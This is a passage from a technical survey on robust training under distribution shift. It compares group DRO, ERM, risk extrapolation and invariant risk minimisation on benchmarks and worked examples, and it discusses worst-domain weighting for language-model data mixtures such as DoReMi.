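On real data, group DRO's results are mostly close to ERM's and sometimes clearly worse. Ye and colleagues tested both methods on three DomainBed datasets, holding out each domain in turn. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, OfficeHome shows everyday objects in different styles, and Terra Incognita is the camera-trap data of Beery and colleagues. They also tested on Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours across hospitals from the WILDS collection of real-world datasets, and on NICO, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. The groups were the training domains.

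| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.5 ± 0.0% | 80.4 ± 0.3% |
| OfficeHome | 63.3 ± 0.2% | 63.2 ± 0.2% |
| Terra Incognita | 42.6 ± 0.9% | 36.8 ± 1.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 94.7 ± 0.1% | 95.2 ± 0.2% |
| NICO | 72.1 ± 1.6% | 71.0 ± 0.4% |

The largest difference is on the camera traps, where group DRO loses almost six points. Some sites may produce pictures that are harder to classify, for instance because the pictures are darker, and group DRO would then concentrate on those sites as it does on any noisy domain. Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation.

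Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison on chest X-rays, training on two American collections and testing on one from a hospital outside the United States. With settings chosen on the training domains, the average AUROC over eight diagnoses was 0.862 for ERM and 0.856 for group DRO. For pneumonia alone, it was 0.718 for ERM and 0.725 for group DRO, with standard deviations of about 0.05.

Other methods have not done much better. In the original DomainBed comparison, no method reliably beat ERM. Ye and colleagues compared 15 alternatives, and none consistently beat ERM both on datasets where correlations change and on datasets with new kinds of input. Zhang and colleagues report that, in an early evaluation on WILDS, neither IRM nor CORAL (which aligns the features' means and covariances across domains) improved on ERM on any of seven datasets.

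On Camelyon17, IRM and CORAL were both more than ten percentage points worse than ERM. But Ye and colleagues, who started from pre-trained weights, got 95.0% for IRM and 94.2% for CORAL on the same dataset, about the same as for ERM. The ranking of methods may therefore depend on the training set-up.

### Do the natural benchmarks contain harmful unstable features?

A method designed to ignore unstable features can only beat ERM if the ERM model relies on a feature whose link to the label weakens or reverses in the test domain. These results are often taken as a failure of such methods, but Lynch and colleagues argue that DomainBed (apart from its coloured digits), WILDS and NICO contain no such unstable correlation by design. In one of their examples, a set of satellite images in WILDS, the mix of labels differs between Africa and the rest of the world. The test images are several years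 newer than the training images, but they do not reverse that pattern.

Ye and colleagues tried to measure the difference. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution, and let $z$ stand for the features that do not determine the label. They define *diversity shift* on the set $S$ of feature values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and *correlation shift* on the set $T$ of values that occur in both:

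$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\frac12\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\frac12\int_T\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. For example, if a single training domain of coloured digits has a mismatch rate of 10% and the test domain has a rate of 90%, the diversity shift is zero because the same two colours occur in both domains. The correlation shift is 0.8 because the probability of each label given the colour changes by 0.8.

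Nobody has a list of the relevant features for real images, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training examples from test examples and use the features it learns to estimate diversity shift and correlation shift. On the coloured digits, the estimates were 0 for diversity shift and 0.67 for correlation shift, which suggests that the second is somewhat low.

By this measure, diversity shift dominates in PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, while correlation shift dominates in NICO, CelebA and the coloured digits. Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset from the paper that supplied the cow example, therefore mainly tests new kinds of input. But the two categories overlap in practice. If a model relies on grass and the new site has only sand, the shift counts as diversity because the sand is new, but the model still fails because it relies on an unstable feature.

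Some held-out domains may not differ meaningfully from the training domains. In the intensive-care data without a planted feature, ERM trained on the other regions scored 0.879 in the South, while a model trained on Southern patients scored 0.852. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the South probably doesn't have a different distribution for this task, and that its results can't be used to judge the methods.

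On chest X-rays, ERM performs worse at a hospital it wasn't trained on. For pneumonia, it scored 0.718, compared with 0.841 for a model trained at the test hospital. But that gap doesn't measure the harm done by unstable features, because the model trained at the test hospital can also exploit that hospital's own unstable features. Nobody knows how to remove every unstable feature from a chest X-ray. The planted tests have a better control because an experimenter can remove the colour from the digits, and ERM then scores over 70%.

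## Do extrapolation and invariance penalties solve the problem?

Risk extrapolation and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can both remove an unstable feature that group DRO keeps, but only if the training domains differ in the right ways. Both methods penalise inconsistent behaviour across training domains, so they can select a model with higher risk in every training domain if it is more consistent. Group DRO never selects such a model, which is why it kept the thermometer in the heater example.

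### Negative domain weights

Group DRO takes the worst case over mixtures of the training domains with non-negative weights that sum to one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* still requires the weights to sum to one but lets each fall as low as $-\alpha$. With two domains and $\alpha=0.5$, for example, the weights can be 1.5 and −0.5. The minimax version of the method, MM-REx, minimises the worst case over this larger set.

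The worst weighting has a simple form. Start by giving each of the $m$ domains the lowest allowed weight, $-\alpha$. The weights must sum to one, so $1+m\alpha$ is left to hand out, and the total is largest if all of it goes to the domain with the highest risk. Therefore

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge-\alpha}}\ \sum_e\lambda_eR_e(f)\;=\;(1+m\alpha)\max_eR_e(f)\;-\;\alpha\sum_eR_e(f).$$

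Setting $\alpha=0$ gives group DRO. With two domains the right-hand side becomes

$$R_{\text{high}}+\alpha\,(R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}),$$

so MM-REx is group DRO plus a penalty on the gap between the two risks. Lowering the risk only in the easier domain makes this objective worse. As $\alpha$ grows, only models with nearly equal risks can compete.

The other version, V-REx, penalises the variance of the risks:

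$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\bigr)+\sum_eR_e(f).$$

With $\beta=0$ this is ERM with equal domain weights, and a very large $\beta$ again forces the risks to be equal. The paper recommends V-REx in practice because it is simpler and trains more stably.

### Why equal risks remove colour

In the coloured-digit task, colour mismatches the label in 10% of images in one training domain and 20% in the other. Take any fixed model, and let $A$ be its average loss on images whose colour matches the label and $C$ its average loss on the rest. These two averages are the same in both domains, because shape and colour go wrong independently. In a domain with mismatch rate $p$ the model's risk is

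$$R_p=(1-p)A+pC.$$

If the risks at $p=0.1$ and $p=0.2$ are equal, then $A=C$ and the risk is the same at every mismatch rate, including the test domain's 90% and 50%, where colour carries no information and shape alone is the best predictor. So the model that uses only shape has the lowest risk among all models with equal training risks.

MM-REx reaches the shape model with a finite $\alpha$. Putting weight $-\alpha$ on the 10% domain and $1+\alpha$ on the 20% domain gives a domain with mismatch rate $0.2+0.1\alpha$. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, this rate is above 25%, so colour is less reliable than shape and the model's decisions follow shape. At $\alpha=3$ the rate is 50% and the weight on colour is exactly zero. Larger values give the same model, because the shape model has the same risk under every weighting and any other model has a higher risk at a 50% mismatch rate. At $\alpha=7$ the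 extrapolated domain is the test domain.

The trade-off is that the shape model has a higher risk than the group DRO model in both training domains.

### Why equal risks select the thermometer

The argument about colour assumed that the stable predictor has the same risk in both domains. In the heater example, the stable predictor's risks are 10 and 20, so a method that requires equal risks rules it out.

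With weights $a_1$ on the heater setting and $a_2$ on the thermometer, the risk is again $\sigma^2B+a_2^2$, where

$$B=(1-a_1-a_2)^2+(1-a_2)^2.$$

The second domain never has the lower risk, so the MM-REx objective is

$$(1+\alpha)(20B+a_2^2)-\alpha(10B+a_2^2)=(20+10\alpha)B+a_2^2.$$

This is the risk in a domain with $\sigma^2=20+10\alpha$. MM-REx therefore returns the least-squares fit for a domain noisier than either training domain:

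$$a_1=\frac{1}{21+10\alpha},\qquad a_2=\frac{20+10\alpha}{21+10\alpha}.$$

| $\alpha$ | Extrapolated $\sigma^2$ | Weight on heater | Weight on thermometer | Risk in domain 1 | Risk in domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (group DRO) | 20 | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.032 | 0.968 | 0.947 | 0.957 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 1,020 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
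| Limit | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the allowed weights become more negative, the solution approaches $(0,1)$, which uses the thermometer reading as the prediction and gives the heater no weight. V-REx has the same limit. As intended, extrapolation prepares the model for rooms whose temperatures follow their heaters even less closely. But the stable predictor is the best fit in the opposite limit, as $\sigma^2$ falls to zero. A worst-case method never extrapolates in that direction, because less noise means less risk.

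*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports this weakness. Its experiments use larger versions of the regression and measure the average squared error of the estimated weights. When the noise in the label's effects varied between domains, the error never exceeded 0.008. When the noise in the label varied instead, the error reached 19.2 in one setting where IRM's was 0.10. The paper's algebra leads to the same explanation as the calculation above, which is that equal risks force the model to predict from the effect alone if only the label noise changes.

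In the experiments, subtracting the variance of the label from each risk didn't help, and it raised the error from 0.001 to 0.816 in a setting where the method had worked. In the heater example, subtracting the variance of the label noise, 10 and 20, would work. The stable predictor's adjusted risks are then both zero, and MM-REx selects it exactly for any $\alpha\ge1$. The same baselines failed with group DRO. However, nobody knows these noise levels without already knowing the stable predictor.

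The paper proves that, in linear models where the label noise stays fixed, only the causal predictor has equal risks in all domains. The result requires three domains for every feature, each holding that feature at a different constant value. If a predictor gives some feature the wrong weight, its risk is a quadratic function of the value at which that feature is held. A quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so the three risks can't all be equal. With ten features, this design needs 30 domains.

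### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM compares best predictors between domains instead of risks. Arjovsky and colleagues write the model as a representation $\Phi$ followed by a final predictor $w$, and solve a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_eR_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

IRM's constraints allow only invariant predictors, and it selects the one with the lowest total risk. Each constraint contains a training problem, so the whole problem is very hard to solve directly.

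The obvious shortcut of penalising the distance between each domain's best $w$ and the shared one fails in the heater example. Suppose the representation multiplies the thermometer reading by a small number $c$. Each domain's best predictor then multiplies the scaled reading by a large number to undo the shrinking, so the distance grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. The penalty is zero at $c=0$, the correct answer, but its growth near that point would push gradient descent away from the solution.

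The practical version, IRMv1, uses a gradient instead of a distance. It also fixes $w$ at 1, because otherwise the model could shrink the penalty by rescaling $\Phi$ and $w$ in opposite directions without changing any prediction. The whole network becomes $\Phi$, and training minimises

$$\sum_e\Bigl[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\|^2\Bigr].$$

The penalty is zero when multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would not improve the fit in any domain. For a linear model with coefficients $v$ the chain rule turns this into the condition

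$$v\cdot\nabla R_e(v)=0\quad\text{for every training domain } e.$$

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, a linear predictor meets this condition exactly when it splits into a linear representation and a final predictor that is optimal in every domain.

For the heater example, differentiating the risk gives

$$\tfrac12\,v\cdot\nabla R_{\sigma^2}(v)=a_2^2-\sigma^2K,\qquad K=(a_1+a_2)(1-a_1-a_2)+a_2(1-a_2).$$

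This must be zero for both $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $K=0$, so $a_2=0$. $K=0$ then reduces to $a_1(1-a_1)=0$, so $a_1$ is 0 or 1. The only solutions are the stable predictor $(1,0)$ and the zero predictor. Their total risks are 30 and 60, so IRM selects the stable predictor.

IRMv1 gets close to the solution but doesn't reach it, because moving slightly away from it raises the penalty very slowly while the training risk falls quickly. Even with $\lambda$ at one million, the best model gives the thermometer a weight of about 0.026.

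Like group DRO, IRMv1 and V-REx lose their effect once a neural network has fitted nearly every training example. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* shows that long ordinary training on coloured digits drives both penalties down while the network still relies on colour. But a strong penalty applied too early pushes the network towards a constant output. The researchers got good results by raising the penalty sharply after about 100 passes through the data. They also tried 340 random settings on each of three versions of the task with uneven mixes of digits or shades. At strong imbalance, V-REx beat random guessing in 2.0% to 23.7% of the trials, and IRM did so in none.

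### What has to differ between the domains

The heater example favours IRM more than it appears to, because its two domains differ both in how much the heater settings vary and in how closely the room follows them, and IRM needs both differences. The next table shows the effect of changing one noise source at a time. Unless a row lists other values, the heater settings and the room's noise have variance 10 and the thermometer's noise has variance 1. Each pair gives the weights on the heater and the thermometer.

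| What differs between the training domains | Lowest risk among predictors with equal risks | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of heater settings (10 and 20) | (0.091, 0.909) | (0.091, 0.909) |
| Thermometer noise (1 and 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Room noise (10 and 20) | (0, 1) | (−0.113, 1) |
| Heater settings and room noise (10 and 20) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

In the first row, the best way to combine the two features is the same in both domains, so neither method drops the thermometer. The resulting predictor would still fail if someone later replaced the instrument. Both methods give the stable predictor only in the second row, where the thermometer behaves differently between domains.

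In the third row, IRM fails even though the predictor it selects meets its invariance criterion. The combination $-0.113X_1+X_2$ is an unbiased predictor of the temperature in both domains, so it counts as invariant, and its risk is only 1.13. The stable predictor is also invariant, but its risks are 10 and 20, so IRM selects the combination, which has the lower total risk. More domains of the same kind wouldn't help, since the combination stays unbiased at any level of room noise.

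Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem that rules out such cases for linear data. It requires the training domains to be in "linear general position", which roughly means that each new domain adds a constraint the others don't imply. With $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$, the theorem requires about $d-r+d/r$ domains. For a 784-pixel image and a representation of rank 10, that is about 850. They call the theorem pessimistic and report that two domains were often enough in their experiments.

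### Too few domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact number for a simple classification model. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and every feature is Gaussian with a mean that changes sign with the label. The stable features have the same mean and variance in all domains, while the $d_e$ unstable ones have means and variances that depend on the domain. The classifier's input is an invertible linear mixture of all the features.

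Apart from degenerate cases, IRM finds the best stable predictor if there are more than $d_e$ training domains. If there are $d_e$ or fewer and the means are linearly independent, its solution always uses unstable features.

An example with two domains and two unstable features, each with variance 1, shows why. When the label is $+1$, the features' means are 2 and 1 in the first domain, and 1 and 2 in the second. Each feature's link to the label changes between domains, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both. IRM therefore does not penalise using the sum, and including it lowers the risk. If these means are −1 and −2 at test time, the sum has mean −3, which indicates the wrong label. In general, each domain imposes one linear equation on the weights of such a combination, so when there are as many unstable features as domains, some combination always satisfies all the equations.

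The coloured digits meet the threshold because they have more domains (two) than unstable features (one). Photographs probably have many more unstable features than there are domains available. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a model using only unstable features can satisfy the IRM constraint and make fewer errors than the best stable predictor in training domains where those features are informative enough.

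The result for non-linear models instead uses a representation that returns only the stable features for inputs close to those seen in training and all the features everywhere else. On the training domains, this representation looks almost perfectly invariant. With 100 unstable features of variance 1, a predictor built on it can differ from the stable predictor on fewer than four training examples in a million. In a domain far from the training ones, that predictor behaves like ERM, and if the unstable correlations reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong more than 95% of the time. Penalties on the variance of the risks also fail to rule out this construction.

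This proves that the penalty can't rule out a bad model, but it doesn't prove that training would find one. With 100 unstable features and two training domains, the theorem also requires the new mean to lie about 34 standard deviations from each training mean for the construction to match ERM on 98% of test examples. This distance is equivalent to 3.4 standard deviations per feature, so it is less extreme than it sounds.

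Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, show when IRM does have an advantage. If the label's relation to the full input is the same in every domain and only the mix of inputs changes, ERM and IRM converge to the same model and need similar amounts of data. If some inputs are effects of the label, or share a hidden cause with it, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data, but IRM can get close to the stable predictor if the data come from a linear or polynomial model and there are enough domains. The number of domains required is on the order of $n^p$ for $n$ inputs and a polynomial of degree $p$, so a quadratic model with 100 inputs would need thousands.

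They add that many datasets may contain no effects of the label, as when a person labels an existing photograph. In the coloured-digit task, the label comes first and determines the colour, which is the case that favours IRM.

### When the practical penalty misses the invariance

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all of a model's outputs together would lower its loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* uses the two-bit version of the coloured digits, with squared error and labels of $+1$ and $-1$, to show that this test is weaker than the original constraint.

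Make shape more reliable, so that it is wrong in 10% of cases instead of 25%, and let colour be wrong in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training domains. Let $a$ be the model's output, in the direction shape indicates, when shape and colour agree, and $b$ its output when they disagree. The IRMv1 condition depends linearly on the colour's mismatch rate, so if it holds at two rates it holds at all of them. It comes down to two equations:

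$$(a-b)\bigl[0.8(a+b)-1\bigr]=0,\qquad 0.9a^2+0.1b^2=0.9a-0.1b.$$

If $a=b$, colour has no influence and the output is either 0 or 0.8, where 0.8 gives the stable predictor. The first equation also holds when $a+b=1.25$, which gives outputs of 0.956 and 0.294, one for agreement and one for disagreement. These solutions depend on colour and still pass the test at every mismatch rate. The original IRM constraint rejects them, because a final predictor free to treat the two outputs separately would improve on them in each domain.

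| Predictor | Output when shape and colour agree | Output when they disagree | Loss, 20% domain | Loss, 25% domain | Loss, 90% domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does and has a higher loss in the reversed domain. Adding domains helps only if it brings the average mismatch rate between about 29% and 71%. Networks trained on images with these error rates also got no benefit from the penalty, though they did no worse than ERM.

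The false solutions appear once shape is reliable enough to be wrong in fewer than about 14.6% of cases. In the original task, which made IRM's reputation, shape is wrong in 25% of cases, and the false solutions don't exist because the corresponding equations have no real roots.

The original IRM constraint also has problems, one of which is that it can fail on finite data. If shape is wrong in 25% of cases in every training domain, and colour is wrong in 10%, 20% and 30% of cases in the three domains, requiring the IRMv1 gradient to be exactly zero gives the stable predictor. But if sampling shifts each of these rates by half a percentage point or less, only the zero predictor meets the constraint. So in practice the penalty weight must stay finite and grow with the amount of data, and nobody has a principled way of choosing it.

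The other problem arises when two predictors are both invariant. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* constructs a case where one has a loss of 0.47 in every domain and the other has a loss of $0.47+0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies by domain. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training domains, IRM picks the second predictor, whose loss approaches 0.50 in the worst unseen domain.

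### ERM in a repeated game

If these methods are so fragile, perhaps no method does much better than ERM. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) prove a result of this kind for an online learning game with many rounds. In each round, a player chooses a model, and then an opponent chooses weights for a fixed set of domains. The player's loss is the model's risk under those weights. After $T$ rounds, the player's regret is their total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight.

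In this game, ERM chooses the model with the lowest total risk over all rounds so far. In the $\theta$ example, where the best $\theta$ for a mixture is the weight on the second domain, ERM plays the average of the weights seen so far. Round $t$ adds at most $1/t$ to the regret, so the total regret after 100 rounds is at most 5.2, or 0.052 per round.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for non-negative weights, no algorithm can improve on this logarithmic growth by more than a constant factor, so in that sense ERM is minimax-optimal for interpolation. The proof assumes that the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, and that no single model is best for every domain.

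Extrapolation, as in MM-REx, allows slightly negative weights, which makes the game much harder because a weighted difference of two convex losses need not be convex. For example, with $f_1(x)=x^2$ and $f_2(x)=x^4+x^2/(2\alpha)$, the weights $1+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ give $(\tfrac12+\alpha)x^2-\alpha x^4$, which falls without limit for large $x$. If the opponent reacts to each move, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret shrinks. If the opponent has to fix all the weights in advance, the average regret can shrink, but achieving this is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. The total regret then grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$. A noisy form of ERM, which adds a random linear term before minimising, matches that rate if it has an oracle that solves the hard minimisation problem.

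The game doesn't show that ERM is safe in the next new domain. The player sees the risks of each new domain after playing and can adapt, so a large early loss hardly affects the average. A hospital that deploys a model once has no later rounds in which to recover. The game also compares the player with the best single model for the domains that turned up. In the heater example, every mixture of the two training domains favours the thermometer, so using it is the right choice in the game. No weighting of those domains, even with negative weights, produces one where the thermometer is broken.

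### Which features invariance identifies

In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) asks what one could learn from invariance with unlimited data. Patel calls a set of features invariant if the label's full distribution, given those features, is the same in all domains. Three conditions determine which sets are invariant. First, the mechanism that produces the label, including its noise, never changes. Second, for every set that contains a direct or indirect effect of the label, the label's distribution given that set differs between at least two domains. Third, the same is true for every set that omits a direct cause of the label.

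The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects. There can be many. For example, if an electricity meter records how much the heater uses, the heater setting is invariant both alone and together with the meter reading. The direct causes are the smallest invariant set.

The second and third conditions can fail separately. If only the heater settings vary between domains, the heater and thermometer together form an invariant set, so the data don't reveal that the thermometer is unstable. If only the thermometer's noise varies, even the empty set is invariant, because the temperature has the same distribution in every domain. If both vary, the heater setting is the only invariant set. The original heater example violates the first condition because its label noise changes, so under Patel's definition even the heater setting is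 not invariant. IRM avoids this by comparing only average labels, a weaker requirement.

Testing for invariance on finite data is difficult too. In Patel's experiments, two natural tests with a nominal false rejection rate of 5% wrongly rejected an invariant set 49.3% and 100% of the time. The test Patel chose came closer to 5% but still rejected too often.

### The cost of finding an invariant set

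Someone who knew every variance and correlation exactly might still be unable to find an invariant set of features. Gu and colleagues study linear regression with two domains and ask whether any non-empty set of features has the same non-zero least-squares coefficients in both. Checking one set is easy, but 30 features have more than a billion possible sets. They prove that the question is NP-hard, even when the data determine the causal predictor uniquely.

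Researchers often get around hard selection problems by accepting an approximate answer. In ordinary regression with many irrelevant features, for example, a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values gives good predictions with little computation, even when it doesn't pick exactly the right features. Gu and colleagues show that this approach doesn't work in general here, because getting a reasonable prediction error is also NP-hard.

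These results concern the hardest cases, and real problems may have helpful structure. The paper's own penalised regression, which moves from the pooled fit towards the causal predictor, has a setting that limits its computation. A low limit is enough if the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure, which the user doesn't need to know in advance. Without such structure, the method may need the highest limit to guarantee that it finds the causal predictor.

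## How is worst-domain training used for language models?

Developers of language models mostly use worst-domain training to decide how much text to take from each source. This serves the first goal set out at the start, doing well on any re-weighting of known domains. A large text collection usually combines web pages, books, code and encyclopedias, and each source counts as a domain. The Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection, has 22 domains. In later stages of training, a domain can also be a subject such as mathematics, or a group of people whose preferences the model should learn.

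The argument for training on the worst domain is that nobody knows in advance what people will use a general model for. Developers can instead tune the mixture of training domains on a set of chosen tasks, but Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) point out in *DoReMi* that this may require training thousands of models, and that the mixture may suit only those tasks. Weighting whole domains also keeps the problem small. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* that it needs one weight per domain rather than one per document, and that it prevents any single document in a larger domain from receiving all the weight.

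### Topics in news and reviews

The early method of Oren and colleagues limits how far the mixture can shift. If topic $z$ makes up a share $p_z$ of the training text, its weight can be at most $p_z/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.2$, no topic can have more than five times its training share. Suppose three topics have shares of 20%, 70% and 10%, and adjusted losses of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. The third topic gets its maximum of 50%, the first gets the remaining 50%, and the second gets nothing. Group DRO would put all the weight on the third.

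Oren and colleagues set a baseline for each of their ten topics using the loss of a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. Newswire is harder to predict than restaurant reviews, so without the baselines, training concentrated almost entirely on news and did little to improve predictions on the reviews. When the method weighted individual sentences instead of topics, perplexity on the reviews rose above 80.

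On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not part of the training text, the robust model's perplexity was 4 points lower than the ordinary model's. This is a mild test of a new domain, since hotel and restaurant reviews share topics such as service. On the restaurant reviews, the robust model was better at typical sentences about food and staff, while the ordinary model was better at news-like sentences about accidents and addresses.

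### DoReMi

DoReMi uses group DRO to choose the data for a model, and then trains that model in the ordinary way. It has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on some initial mixture, such as the collection's default one.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO. The loss in each domain is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's, and the usual exponential update adjusts the domain weights. Average these weights over the whole run.
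3. Sample a new training set according to the averaged weights, and train the large model on it.

If $R_e$ is the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word) in domain $e$, the second step aims at

$$\min_\theta\max_{q\in\Delta}\sum_e q_e\,\bigl[R_e(\theta)-R_e(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the *excess loss*, which allows for text that is inherently hard to predict. Suppose the proxy's loss is 3.10 on chat logs and 1.80 on court rulings, and the reference model's is 3.05 and 1.20. The excess losses are then 0.05 and 0.60, which suggests that the proxy has almost nothing left to learn from the chat logs but could improve a lot on the rulings. If the two domains start with equal weights and the step size is 1, one update based on raw losses would give the chat logs 79% of the weight, while one based on excess losses would give them 37%.

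Xie and colleagues tested whether both parts of the difference between the proxy model's loss and the reference model's loss matter. Using only the proxy's loss gives more weight to the hardest domains, and using only the negative of the reference model's loss gives more weight to the easiest. Neither version matched the accuracy of the full method.

In the convex theory, however, this baseline should change nothing, because the reference model is a pooled fit and optimising against a pooled fit returns the same fit. If so, DoReMi's new weights must come mainly from the course of training rather than its end point. Early in training, domains gain weight according to how far the proxy lags behind the finished reference model. This fits what Xie and colleagues observed, which is that the weights vary mostly near the start of a run.

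The method moved most of the weight to web text when it was run on the Pile with small models of 280 million parameters. The table shows some of the changes.

| Domain | Default share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Code (GitHub) | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 10.7% | 0.5% |
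| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 10.5% | 0.4% |

A model with 8 billion parameters trained on this mixture had lower perplexity in all 22 domains than one trained on the default mixture, even in the domains given less weight. Its average accuracy on five tasks, mostly question answering, was 6.5 percentage points higher. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps, while the default model took 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one.

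Surprisingly, the large model predicted scientific papers better after seeing so few of them. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples to learn very predictable text. They suggest it also needs few examples of nearly random text, because an untrained model already gives each possible next token about the same probability. Text of medium difficulty would then benefit most from the space this frees in the training data, and what the model learns from it may carry over to the other domains.

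The proxy itself was less successful. With 280 million parameters, it beat an ordinary model of the same size in 19 of the 22 domains, but with 1 billion it was worse in all 22. The larger proxy's weights still helped the 8-billion-parameter model, though less than the smaller proxy's weights did, and they favoured a different collection of web text. DoReMi's results therefore support using group DRO to choose data but not to train the final model. Xu and colleagues conclude that evidence that data strategies carry over from small models to large ones remains limited.

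### Weights that don't settle

Large language models are usually trained on each document only once, so every update of the domain weights relies on a new, noisy sample. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, found that DoReMi's weights fluctuate widely throughout training. Their method learns a probability distribution over mixtures instead of a single set of weights, and is designed to lower the loss on validation text rather than improve worst-case performance.

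They compared the resulting mixtures by training models with 1 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens from 17 domains of the Pile. Average accuracy on 13 tasks was 45.75% with weights chosen by hand, 47.94% with DoReMi's weights and 48.50% with their own. Finding DoReMi's weights took 87 times as much computation as finding theirs. A mixture labelled "Pile-CC", the name of the web-page domain, scored 47.83%. If this means training on web pages alone, DoReMi's weights improved on that by only 0.11 points.

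In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the worst-case objective but change how the group weights are updated. Their method penalises group weights that are far from equal, and it updates the model using an extrapolation from the last two sets of group weights. For a single artificial neuron, whose loss is not convex, they prove that the method comes within a constant factor of the best achievable worst-case error, even if some labels are arbitrarily wrong. The proof assumes conditions on the input distribution and doesn't extend to whole networks.

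Cao and colleagues then tried the update on Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, by continuing its training on up to 92.4 million tokens. Average accuracy on 11 tasks was 49.87%, compared with 48.91% for a DoReMi-style update. One task, answering yes-or-no questions, accounted for about two-thirds of that gap, and without it the lead shrinks to 0.34 percentage points. They present the test as an illustration, and it used less than a thousandth of the text in the comparison by Yuan and colleagues.

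Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, question whether domains with high loss should get more weight. They keep the amount of text from each domain fixed and multiply each domain's loss by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{loss}}$. High-loss domains therefore count for less, which they justify on the grounds that these domains also produce noisier gradients. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way on 240 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code scored 7.84 points higher on average over five benchmarks than one trained on the same mixture with equal factors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gain was 17.06 points.

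This is evidence against following the raw loss, but it is weaker evidence about DoReMi, whose excess loss can also be small in a high-loss domain. Each result comes from a single run and is compared with equal factors, not with a worst-case method. It is also unclear whether to change a domain's share of the text or the weight of its loss. Yuan and colleagues got a lower validation loss by changing the share, and Xie and colleagues suspect that weighting the loss held back their larger proxy. In Li and colleagues' experiments, weighting the loss improved both general knowledge and mathematics, while changing the shares did not improve both.

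### Several teachers and one student

*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* applies group DRO to a later stage of training. A student model with 3 billion parameters learns from three specialised teachers, one for mathematics, one for code and one for following instructions. The student writes its own answers, and the relevant teacher is used to compute a loss that measures how far the student's probabilities for each next token are from the teacher's. The three subjects share one training budget, and the method optimises for the worst case over subjects so that none falls behind.

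Plain group DRO had three problems. First, the subject with the highest measured loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. Outside sudden spikes, the gap between the two highest losses was smaller than the typical noise more than half the time. Second, a burst in the code loss raised the weight on code from 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed high afterward. Group DRO's weights depend on the sum of all past losses, so a spike affects them permanently. Third, losses from different teachers have different scales. With the raw losses, code eventually received the whole budget, although instruction following had worsened most from its own best level.

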